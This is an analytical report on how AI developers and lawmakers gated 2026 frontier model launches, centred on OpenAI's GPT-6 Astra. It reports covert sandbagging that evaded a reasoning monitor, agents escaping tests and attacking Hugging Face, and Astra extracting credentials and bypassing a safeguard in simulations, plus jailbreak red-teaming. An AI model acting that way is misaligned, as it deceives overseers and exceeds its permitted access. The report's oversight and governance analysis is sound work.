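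| Predicting how mutations affect a human protein | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Predicting which animals' cells bat coronaviruses can enter | Critical | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Predicting mutations as a virus and its bacterial host evolve | Critical | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

For the four High tests, these scores count every refusal as a correct answer, because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions may be able to answer some of the questions it refuses. Astra correctly answered 38 of the 60 questions about hands-on knowledge, or 63.33%. Counting the 16 it declined to answer fully raises its score to 54, or 90%, which is above the 80% threshold. Astra passed three of the four High thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution.

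Astra reached none of the Critical thresholds. Three of the four tests were new, so OpenAI published their thresholds together with Astra's scores. OpenAI set these thresholds after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls them preliminary. Outsiders can't tell from the card whether OpenAI chose them before it saw the scores. The order probably made no difference this time, since Astra missed all three by a wide margin. Astra also fell far short on the two older tests that OpenAI was retiring, scoring 0% on one, against a threshold of 30%, and about 11% on the other, against 90%.

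The criteria are vaguer in the other two areas. In a test of AI research skills, Astra fixed about 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments. OpenAI writes that this was below its threshold for High but does not give the threshold in the text. For cybersecurity, OpenAI used a mixture of benchmarks and expert tests, with no single pass mark, to judge that Astra had reached the Critical level. In one expert test, Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a widely used browser. Experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the browser's usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break the official release.

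The card also includes evidence against the stricter rating that OpenAI chose. Irregular, an outside security firm, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

### Problems that were still open at launch

OpenAI disclosed Astra's main unsolved problem, which is that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Testers told Astra to secretly do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of those from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

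This finding also affects the rest of the card, because a low score on the Critical biology tests is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. Astra hid its underperformance in this experiment on testers' instructions, so the result does not show that it would do so on its own. Still, a good launch record would list the problem beside every conclusion it affects, including the finding that Astra is not Critical in biology.

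Another open item was an unfinished test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent. It also said that limited testing time restricted the depth of its analysis. The launch would have had to wait if a gate had made this test a blocking criterion. OpenAI instead recorded the gap and launched. Recording the gap is more useful to readers than omitting it, but they still have to work out how much it matters.

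### Where the reasons are

OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to publish its reasoning for the decision on each major deployment. The closest passage in the Astra card is at the start of the safeguards chapter, which OpenAI describes as a summary of an internal Safeguards Report. That report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch.

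The passage identifies the decision-makers by office and gives their conclusion, but no names, date, conditions or objections. It probably means that the SAG recommended the launch, but the sentence would also be true if the SAG had recommended a narrower release and the leadership had overruled it. Another sentence stating the SAG's recommendation separately from the leadership's decision would make clear which happened without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

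OpenAI gives some of its reasoning in the card's opening summary, which it reproduced in the *Safety overview* issued with the release. According to that summary, most of the monitoring failures occurred when testers told Astra to evade the monitors, and Astra broke safety and security rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's alignment tests. These are relevant reasons for accepting the risk, but they don't show how bad the results would have had to be for OpenAI to delay the launch.

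Anthropic must give its reasons for offering a model in a part of the Risk Report called the risk-benefit determination. OpenAI's framework has no equally explicit requirement to weigh benefits against risks in public. But most models in a Risk Report are already on sale, so the determination usually explains why Anthropic continues to offer a model. Its reasons for the original launch may have been different.

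Google splits its published record differently. When it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a model card and a separate report on the tests it had run under its Frontier Safety Framework. The report is the one to read for a launch decision, because it covers whether the model had reached the Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). For a model below every level, that finding effectively decides whether it can launch.

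### What stays inside the company

The most complete records are internal. OpenAI employees may request a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's (SAG's) recommendation. An employee who suspects that the leadership overruled the SAG could compare the summary with what OpenAI then did.

OpenAI's companion document of May 2026 adds a record, absent from the older framework, of why OpenAI considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions this justification "may no longer hold". For example, if OpenAI accepted a risk because only vetted companies could use a model, the record should show that the approval needs to be reviewed before the model is released to everyone. OpenAI does not promise to publish these conditions, so outsiders may not know when one of them occurs.

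Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy promised the unredacted Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance. Those staff now receive a version with minimal redactions, and the policy instead guarantees at least 200 unredacted copies. Anthropic said it made the change because the company had grown and because some information important to the risk assessment is too sensitive to share so widely.

The reason is plausible, especially since a leak could help someone steal or misuse a model. But Anthropic relies on these readers to object if the public version leaves out too much. The policy does not specify who chooses the 200 or whether they must include people outside the teams that wrote the report. If most of them had worked on the models under review, this check would be much weaker, even with 200 readers.

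Google DeepMind's response plans, residual risk assessments and safety cases would cover much of a launch record, including the evidence and the remaining risk. Google DeepMind has not disclosed who signs them or whether it records objections.

### What the companies may leave out

Anthropic has the more detailed rules on redaction. It aims to keep redactions to a minimum and gives a non-exhaustive list of reasons for them: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Since July 2026 the policy has also required the company to disclose that each redaction exists. Anthropic aims to justify each one briefly but warns that the justification will often be very general.

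OpenAI may redact or summarise its disclosures "where necessary", for example to protect safety or intellectual property, and it has no rule requiring it to mark what it leaves out. Readers of a redacted Risk Report can see where passages are missing, but readers of OpenAI's summary of the Safeguards Report know only that the internal version has more detail.

Some omissions from the Astra card are easy to defend. OpenAI did not name the products in which Astra had found new security flaws, because users might not yet have a fix. It also withheld its detailed scenarios for biological attacks, but showed them to selected outsiders for comment. The reasons for these omissions would not justify leaving out who approved the launch or whether anyone objected.

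### Documents that came late or not at all

In spring 2025, Google and OpenAI both released important models without the usual safety document. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25 and published a model card about three weeks later, on April 16. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. Members of the public were already using the experimental version.

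OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, without a system card, saying that it did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model. Developers decide for themselves whether to call a model "not frontier" or a release "experimental", and under either label they can publish the usual document later or not at all, regardless of how many people are using the model.

OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, dated one day after the GPT-4.1 launch, did not close this gap. In it, OpenAI promises disclosures for "major deployments" but does not define the term or set a deadline. In the companion document, OpenAI says that it publishes details of its assessments in system cards or other reporting "when a model launches", but this applies only to models that the document covers.

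OpenAI's practice was better in September 2026 than in 2025. On September 1 it promised in *Path to Astra* that the Astra system card would include more about its tests at launch, and it kept the promise two days later. On September 22 it released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and added an appendix about them to the Astra card the same day, though it could easily have argued that cheaper models did not need one.

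Anthropic also publishes system cards for its new models, but it can publish other parts of the record at different times. It published the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 after the model's system card. The report contains a fuller argument than the card about whether the model might work against the company.

### Corrections after launch

A document published on launch day may change later. OpenAI revised the alignment chapter of the Astra card on September 9, six days after the release. The new text clarifies how the tests relate to Astra's training and which tests OpenAI built after training. It also expands on the tests' limitations, including that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

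These additions are substantial because a good test result is weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere if the model has trained on situations that resemble the test. OpenAI had presented better alignment as one of the main reasons for confidence in Astra, so readers needed this information on September 3. It is not public whether the SAG and the leadership had it when they decided.

OpenAI lists the revisions in a change log at the top of the card, including a September 22 correction to health scores from a misconfigured test. The log is good practice because it lets readers see that the card changed and roughly how. It is still important to read the launch-day version, if a copy is available, when judging the launch decision, because later text can make the original case look more careful than it was.

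Anthropic may publish a Risk Report up to 30 days after the report's coverage date. It may include developments from that period but does not guarantee that it will include all of them, so readers can't assume that a report describes the safeguards in place when it was published. Anthropic introduced this gap in July 2026 so that its staff would not have to work last-minute changes into a long report. The delay probably makes the reports more thorough.

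### Departures that the companies have admitted

The clearest public admission of noncompliance is still the list that Anthropic published in October 2024. Besides the late evaluations, the missing testing techniques and the missing safety buffer, Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced the test tasks its policy specified for autonomous AI without first updating the policy, because it considered the new tasks better and the old rule ambiguous.

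Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. The missing techniques were potentially the most serious, because weak testing can make a dangerous model look safe. The three-day delay was the least serious, and Anthropic had used the time to improve its testing. But reporting such a short delay makes it easier to believe that Anthropic would also report a larger failure.

Anthropic's responses to these lapses are more debatable. It began systematically tracking the gaps in its testing techniques, but it addressed the other lapses by changing the policy. It extended the deadline to six months, clarified the ambiguous rule and replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates. Each change may have been sensible, since a rushed evaluation is worth little. But if a company usually loosens the rules it fails to meet, it will report fewer lapses without becoming more careful.

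No comparable list from OpenAI or Google DeepMind is publicly known. OpenAI has described serious failures in its incident reports, such as the lack of monitoring before the Hugging Face attack, but it did not present them as breaches of its framework. The framework probably did not cover that test, so a list limited to breaches might have left out the most important failure of the year. In its companion document, OpenAI promises to check that document at least every 12 months and to draw up a plan if it finds it has not followed the EU's code of practice, but it does not promise to publish its findings.

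Anthropic's Risk Reports now record departures more regularly than a single list would, and they must also cover any missed goals in its safety roadmap. But Anthropic decides which departures are noteworthy enough to report, and the policy does not require it to publish the yearly external review of whether it followed its own procedures.

### How staff can report a breach

An employee may be the first to notice that a company has skipped a step, so the record also covers how staff can complain. At Anthropic, the people who can receive complaints include the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. This safeguard is useful because the RSO both approves launches and interprets the policy.

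Anthropic documents each report and its findings, and updates the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. The board can therefore notice if several employees raise the same concern and management dismisses it each time. Anthropic also promises to protect employees who make reports against retaliation. If a confirmed breach is serious enough, Anthropic must notify the board, but it says only that it "may" tell the public.

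In February 2026 Anthropic introduced an updated policy on these reports internally, and it published the policy in March. The update added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Asking informally should help when, for example, an employee is unsure whether a launch needed the RSO's approval and wants to check before accusing anyone of breaking the rules.

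OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about possible violations of its framework, or about how the company applies it, through a separate Raising Concerns Policy. It promises to track reports, investigate them appropriately and correct any breach it confirms. Anthropic must tell its board about such reports, but OpenAI's framework itself does not require this. Google DeepMind's framework mentions escalation procedures but does not explain how an employee could use them to challenge a launch.

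## What laws and signed agreements require of a launch

Since January 2026, California law has required some of the documents and complaint channels described above. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. Unlike aviation certification, none of these laws makes a developer wait for a regulator's approval, so frontier developers still make the launch decision themselves. American states can mostly only fine them afterwards. The European Union comes closer to a release gate, because its code of practice commits developers not to proceed while a model's risks are unacceptable.

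| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Gate feature it adds | Can it stop a launch? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Published criteria and a record at launch | No, it provides for fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Much the same, plus a state office that can write further rules | No, it provides for fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
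| Illinois' SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 | A yearly independent check | No, it provides for fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | Criteria set in advance, a default of not proceeding, and a report to the regulator | Not beforehand, but the Commission can act against a model on the market |
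| White House Accord | Signed September 29, 2026 | An outside auditor and a board committee | No, it is voluntary |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | No ruling yet | None so far | A court order could restrict testing |

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

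These companies must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors. It must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company. But the law does not specify who does the review or what result would prevent a launch.

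SB 53 mainly gives legal force to promises that companies used to make voluntarily. If a developer launches a model without the round-the-clock security staff its framework requires, California's attorney general can sue for a penalty. A promise to reduce risk "sufficiently" would be much harder to enforce, so the law gives companies a reason to make vague promises. The maximum penalty of $1 million is also only 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in this group, and a delayed launch could easily cost more.

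The law requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report.

This rule makes it harder for developers to publish documents late or not at all, as happened in spring 2025. A developer can no longer avoid a report by deciding that a model is "not frontier", because the definition depends on computing power. It might still avoid one in some cases by calling a release "experimental". SB 53 does not count a release to outsiders as deployment if its primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so a company could argue that a public trial was mainly a test.

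A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could therefore weaken a criterion, launch a model the same day and explain the change a month later. Anthropic sets itself a stricter deadline, promising in its policy to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

Under SB 53, developers may redact what they publish, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. OpenAI's framework has no such rule. SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Neither prohibition covers statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

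A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The office keeps these summaries confidential. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office, normally within 15 days of discovery. The definition is narrow. For example, it covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, but one that only damages another company's computers would have to meet a different criterion, such as that the model deceived its developer and catastrophic risk materially increased.

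SB 53 also gives employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to report a danger or a violation. The company has to send monthly updates to whoever made the report and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in them. OpenAI's own framework doesn't require it to tell the board about such complaints.

The California legislature considered a stricter law. An earlier draft required annual outside audits starting in 2030, a date that would have given the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. Lawmakers removed the audit requirement. They also lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, according to a later analysis for the legislature. The bill takes "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency, according to another Assembly analysis.

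Two more California measures from 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the people who check AI systems. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, who could then use the certificate as a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and set rules on their independence. Neither proposal required a certificate or an audit before launch. Bills can change considerably before they become law, as SB 53 did, so a developer's duties depend on the final texts.

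### New York and Illinois

The first version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed came closer to a gate. It would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the amendments bring the act into line with SB 53, which has no such ban.

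The final version of New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" frameworks for their models, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act differs from California's law mainly because a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under it. The office could perhaps use this power to require more detail about how a company decides to launch.

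Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first law in the United States to require outside audits of large AI developers. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law also sets requirements for the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, and for publication of the report.

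The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act's framework requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Anthropic already commissions a similar yearly check of its procedures but does not promise to publish it. The Illinois audit should therefore make it harder for a company to hide a skipped step.

An audit would not stop a company from skipping a review, because no launch has to wait for the auditor. If a company released a model in March without a review that its framework required, the auditor might find this out months later. If the framework never required the review, the auditor might have nothing to object to.

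According to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft, Illinois also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, so users and victims cannot sue under it.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce their systemic risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses systemic risk.

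The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with these duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed it. Its safety and security chapter commits them to a sequence of steps.

1. The developer writes a framework with criteria for accepting each systemic risk. For weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, it has to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level.
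2. It identifies the model's systemic risks and analyses them, partly by testing the model.
3. It compares the results with its criteria and leaves a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail.
4. It proceeds with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it doesn't, it must first bring them down to an acceptable level, for instance by adding safeguards and repeating the assessment, or by restricting or withholding the model.
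5. It gives the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time it places the model on the EU market.

Step 4 makes not launching the default, and it also applies to development. As worded, the commitment does not depend on what competitors do, whereas Anthropic's own policy generally does not require it to delay a model in a close race with a careless rival. The Code also covers some risks that the companies' own lists omit. For example, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the Code requires it to assess harmful manipulation.

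Step 1 is the weak point because the developer writes the criteria. The Code requires measurable tiers but does not set the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable. A company could choose a lenient tier, or try to write the marginal-risk argument into its criteria. It must justify its choice to the AI Office, which can compare its criteria with those of other developers. Outsiders will find that comparison harder because the Code requires developers to publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

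The developer must explain in the Model Report why the risks are acceptable, how it made the decision, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate its reasons. This requirement is probably why OpenAI promises in its companion document of May 2026 to record such conditions. The report would answer many questions that a system card leaves open, but it goes to a regulator instead of the public.

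The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the launch. A developer acting in good faith can launch with an interim report and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later.

The Code also requires independent outside evaluators to test a model for the four named risks, with two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside tests for a risk if the model is at least as safe in that respect as one that has already been adequately assessed. It can also skip them if it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The second exception is understandable because few organisations can do this work, but it removes the outside check when a risk is so new or specialised that hardly anyone outside the company knows how to test for it.

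The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, far more than any of the American fines. The Commission can also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing.

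The Commission could use these powers to end a launch that has already happened, but not to block one beforehand. The powers concern the EU market, so a developer that expected trouble there could release the model elsewhere first.

### Federal access and the White House Accord

An executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 asks for a month of federal government access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). An earlier draft asked for 90 days. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

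A month would give testers time before launch, which none of the companies' own policies guarantees. Google has also agreed to share early versions of its models with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. But neither arrangement is known to give the testers a veto.

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The two-page text lists four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

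- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they identify.

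All four concern whether a company's controls work as intended, not whether the company should launch a particular model. An auditor could truthfully report that a monitoring system detects everything it was built to detect, even if the model was too dangerous to release with that system. The accord, as reported, also sets no capability thresholds and gives neither the auditor nor the committee a veto. By contrast, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can already halt a release.

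The companies choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. However, the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which might eventually make their audits comparable.

The accord has no legal force of its own. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The text states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

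The accord may still have had some effect. ITPro reported that when OpenAI announced its agreements with four outside assessors in November, it said the work supported its commitments under the accord. This is only weak evidence, because OpenAI had pledged to admit embedded assessors more than two weeks before it signed the accord.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit of November 16, 2026 could give more legal weight to what a company says about its own safety process. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two older and broader laws. One prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other concerns public nuisances, which are harms to a whole community or a considerable number of people.

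The complaint is mainly about testing. Bonta acknowledges that OpenAI puts safeguards into the models it releases, but alleges that it deliberately removes them or leaves them out while training and experimenting with models, despite knowing that the models can behave deceptively and destructively. He also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it strictly controlled and constantly oversaw these tests. He claims that in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped.

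Bonta also claims that the agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI and accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. He cites more than 80 incidents, but the newspaper notes that this is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He alleges it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

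OpenAI disputes this account. It objects that the suit singles it out for an industry-wide problem, and says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address what its models did. In a statement to the Associated Press, its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also said the company would keep working with the attorney general's office.

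Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, but the court might count violations differently. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

The court order Bonta seeks matters more for release gates. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, the order would direct OpenAI to test and develop its models safely. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines, which may be one reason Bonta chose the broader laws. Another may be that SB 53 holds a company to its own framework, and OpenAI's framework probably did not cover the July test. If a judge required specific safeguards before OpenAI could run a dangerous test, those safeguards would be blocking criteria that OpenAI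 could not rewrite by itself.

No court had ruled on any of the lawsuit's allegations when IBTimes UK reported on the filing. A Reuters article published six days after the filing, *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, reported no further step in court.

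## Four launch decisions of 2026 checked feature by feature

No regulator had to approve GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or Gemini 4 Argon before release, so each developer decided whether to launch through its own process. Astra is the hardest test of a written policy, because OpenAI had committed to stop developing a model as capable as Astra until it had specified how to make it safe. Astra also has the fullest public record of the four launches.

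### Whether OpenAI halted Astra's development

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI also promised extra protection during development for models that were only forecast to reach the Critical level. It had set the Critical threshold for cybersecurity almost 16 months before Astra's test results came in, so this case is a practical example of a capability criterion written before the results.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's finding on Astra | What OpenAI did |
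| --- | --- | --- |
| August 7 | It could not rule out the Critical level | Paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls |
| August 18 | Astra might be Critical, on preliminary evidence | Kept many Astra workloads and its largest planned training run on hold |
| August 28 | No new finding announced | Restarted the large training run |
| September 1 | Astra is Critical | Announced that the safeguards were sufficient for release |
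| September 3 | No change | Began the rollout |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and that its framework required this. The framework in fact requires a halt, but OpenAI stopped only the work that did not meet its new controls.

Accounts also differed on whether the rule already applied. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had determined Astra was Critical. In its own post that day, OpenAI wrote only that Astra "may meet" the threshold. The difference matters because the order to halt applies at the Critical level, which OpenAI did not formally assign to Astra until two weeks later.

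On a lenient reading, OpenAI complied fully, because the halt applied only from September 1 and the company had specified its safeguards by then. But under this reading, the rule would almost never stop anything. A developer could keep a model in the "cannot rule out" category until the safeguards were ready, and then announce both findings together. OpenAI did announce them together, 25 days after its first warning and four days after it restarted the large training run.

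On a strict reading, a company that can't rule out a danger should act as if it were real, so the halt should have begun on August 7. On that reading, OpenAI fell short, because some development continued. However, the framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified the safeguards, even if it hasn't yet built and tested them. OpenAI published a list of new controls on August 7. If that list counted as a specification, the halt could have ended that same day.

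OpenAI probably complied with its rule as written, and it went beyond the rule in one respect by keeping work on hold until it met the controls. Fortune reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI therefore promises a default of no launch in its policy and has partly shown it in practice. But the rule requires so little that complying with it is weak evidence of a working gate.

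According to the GPT-6 Astra System Card, OpenAI also introduced "blocking alignment evaluations" and an initial period of restricted use before making Astra models broadly available inside the company as coding agents. The evaluations are a blocking criterion in the full sense, applied to internal deployment. OpenAI's description of them does not give the score that would have kept Astra out of use.

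### What OpenAI specified for a Critical model

Since OpenAI had not revised its framework, readers have to piece the Critical standard together from several posts.

The first part, published on August 7, listed security measures. OpenAI promised isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection and encryption of the model's weights, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. It also planned to recommend security controls to outside organisations that ran risky tests for it. This last measure closes a gap in a purely internal standard, because a dangerous model can also escape from a contractor's computers.

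By August 18 OpenAI had made its requirements more precise. It required stronger isolation for any job that ran code written by a model and for ordinary software that a model's output might compromise. It designed its network controls so that a single break-in would not open a path to the internet or to other internal networks. An engineer could test this by disabling one barrier and checking whether the next one holds. OpenAI was already investing in automated attacks of this kind.

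These measures protect OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI did not say publicly until September 1 what Astra's safeguards had to achieve for a release. *Path to Astra* names two routes to severe harm that the safeguards must cover.

- Malicious users. The safeguards must "robustly prevent" them from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems, or to carry out complete attacks on such targets.
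- Astra itself. The model must meet a very high standard of alignment, and the safeguards must quickly detect and contain any unauthorised action that could cause significant harm.

In the same post, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough, so the public saw the standard and the verdict on the same day. OpenAI may have had an internal standard weeks earlier. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, told reporters in August that the company had put "requirements and expectations for safe development" in place, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It is not publicly known whether OpenAI set the release standard before it had the test results, or who wrote that standard.

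The standard also has no published limit on how much Astra could reduce the expertise, time, cost or effort needed for a catastrophic attack. OpenAI assessed whether Astra would reduce these in three scenarios: an attack that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that causes billions of dollars of damage.

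### The evidence that the safeguards were sufficient

Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI generated the requests by having other models attack its earlier GPT models, so the comparison somewhat favours Astra. OpenAI took half of the requests from an attacking model it had not used in training, to test whether Astra had simply learned to recognise its training examples.

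The remaining 8.5% got past only one layer. Separate classifiers inspect conversations and can block an answer, and OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts. The release decision should rest on how often an attack gets through all the layers, which OpenAI tested differently. It searched for jailbreaks against the model and its safeguards together, using an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of the search. It found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks, and added mitigations.

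For the second route to harm, OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to use the shortcut in more than half of the runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI warned in the system card that the test covers only two planted services, so it is limited evidence about other work.

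The results of a broader simulation were less perfect. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and found 34 serious signs of misaligned behaviour for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* by Socket, a software security company. In one Astra case, the model extracted a service credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it modified a script to get around a production safeguard. Socket also notes that Astra searched for credentials more often than its predecessor.

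At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 serious cases. OpenAI cautions that internal and external use differ, so this is not a forecast. Astra did about twice as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on this measure, but it can do much more damage in the remaining cases, so a comparison with the previous model cannot establish whether a release is safe.

### What OpenAI restricted at release

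OpenAI released Astra with its dangerous skills largely disabled. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* describes the launch version as limited to defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for security flaws, and blocked from creating exploits, which are programs or techniques that take advantage of a flaw.

OpenAI first reserved more advanced work for a small group of testers and planned to extend it to verified defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to the system card, Astra with ordinary safeguards completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration exploit, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks that test a customer's own defences, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with this access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of arbitrary cyber requests.

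OpenAI therefore launched one model with two different safety arguments. It argues that ordinary users are safe to serve because the model refuses them, and that defenders in Daybreak Blue are safe to serve because it has checked who they are. Individual members must also turn on stronger account security. The second argument would fail if someone stole a member's account, and OpenAI listed compromised trusted users among its threats.

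The card also discloses gaps in the system that monitors Astra for unauthorised actions when customers use it. The system runs while Astra works, so harm can occur before it intervenes. For certain API requests, it can send an alert but can't pause the conversation automatically. An older interface has no such monitoring, though Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time there. OpenAI accepted these gaps and launched. It needed no waiver because no published criterion required complete coverage.

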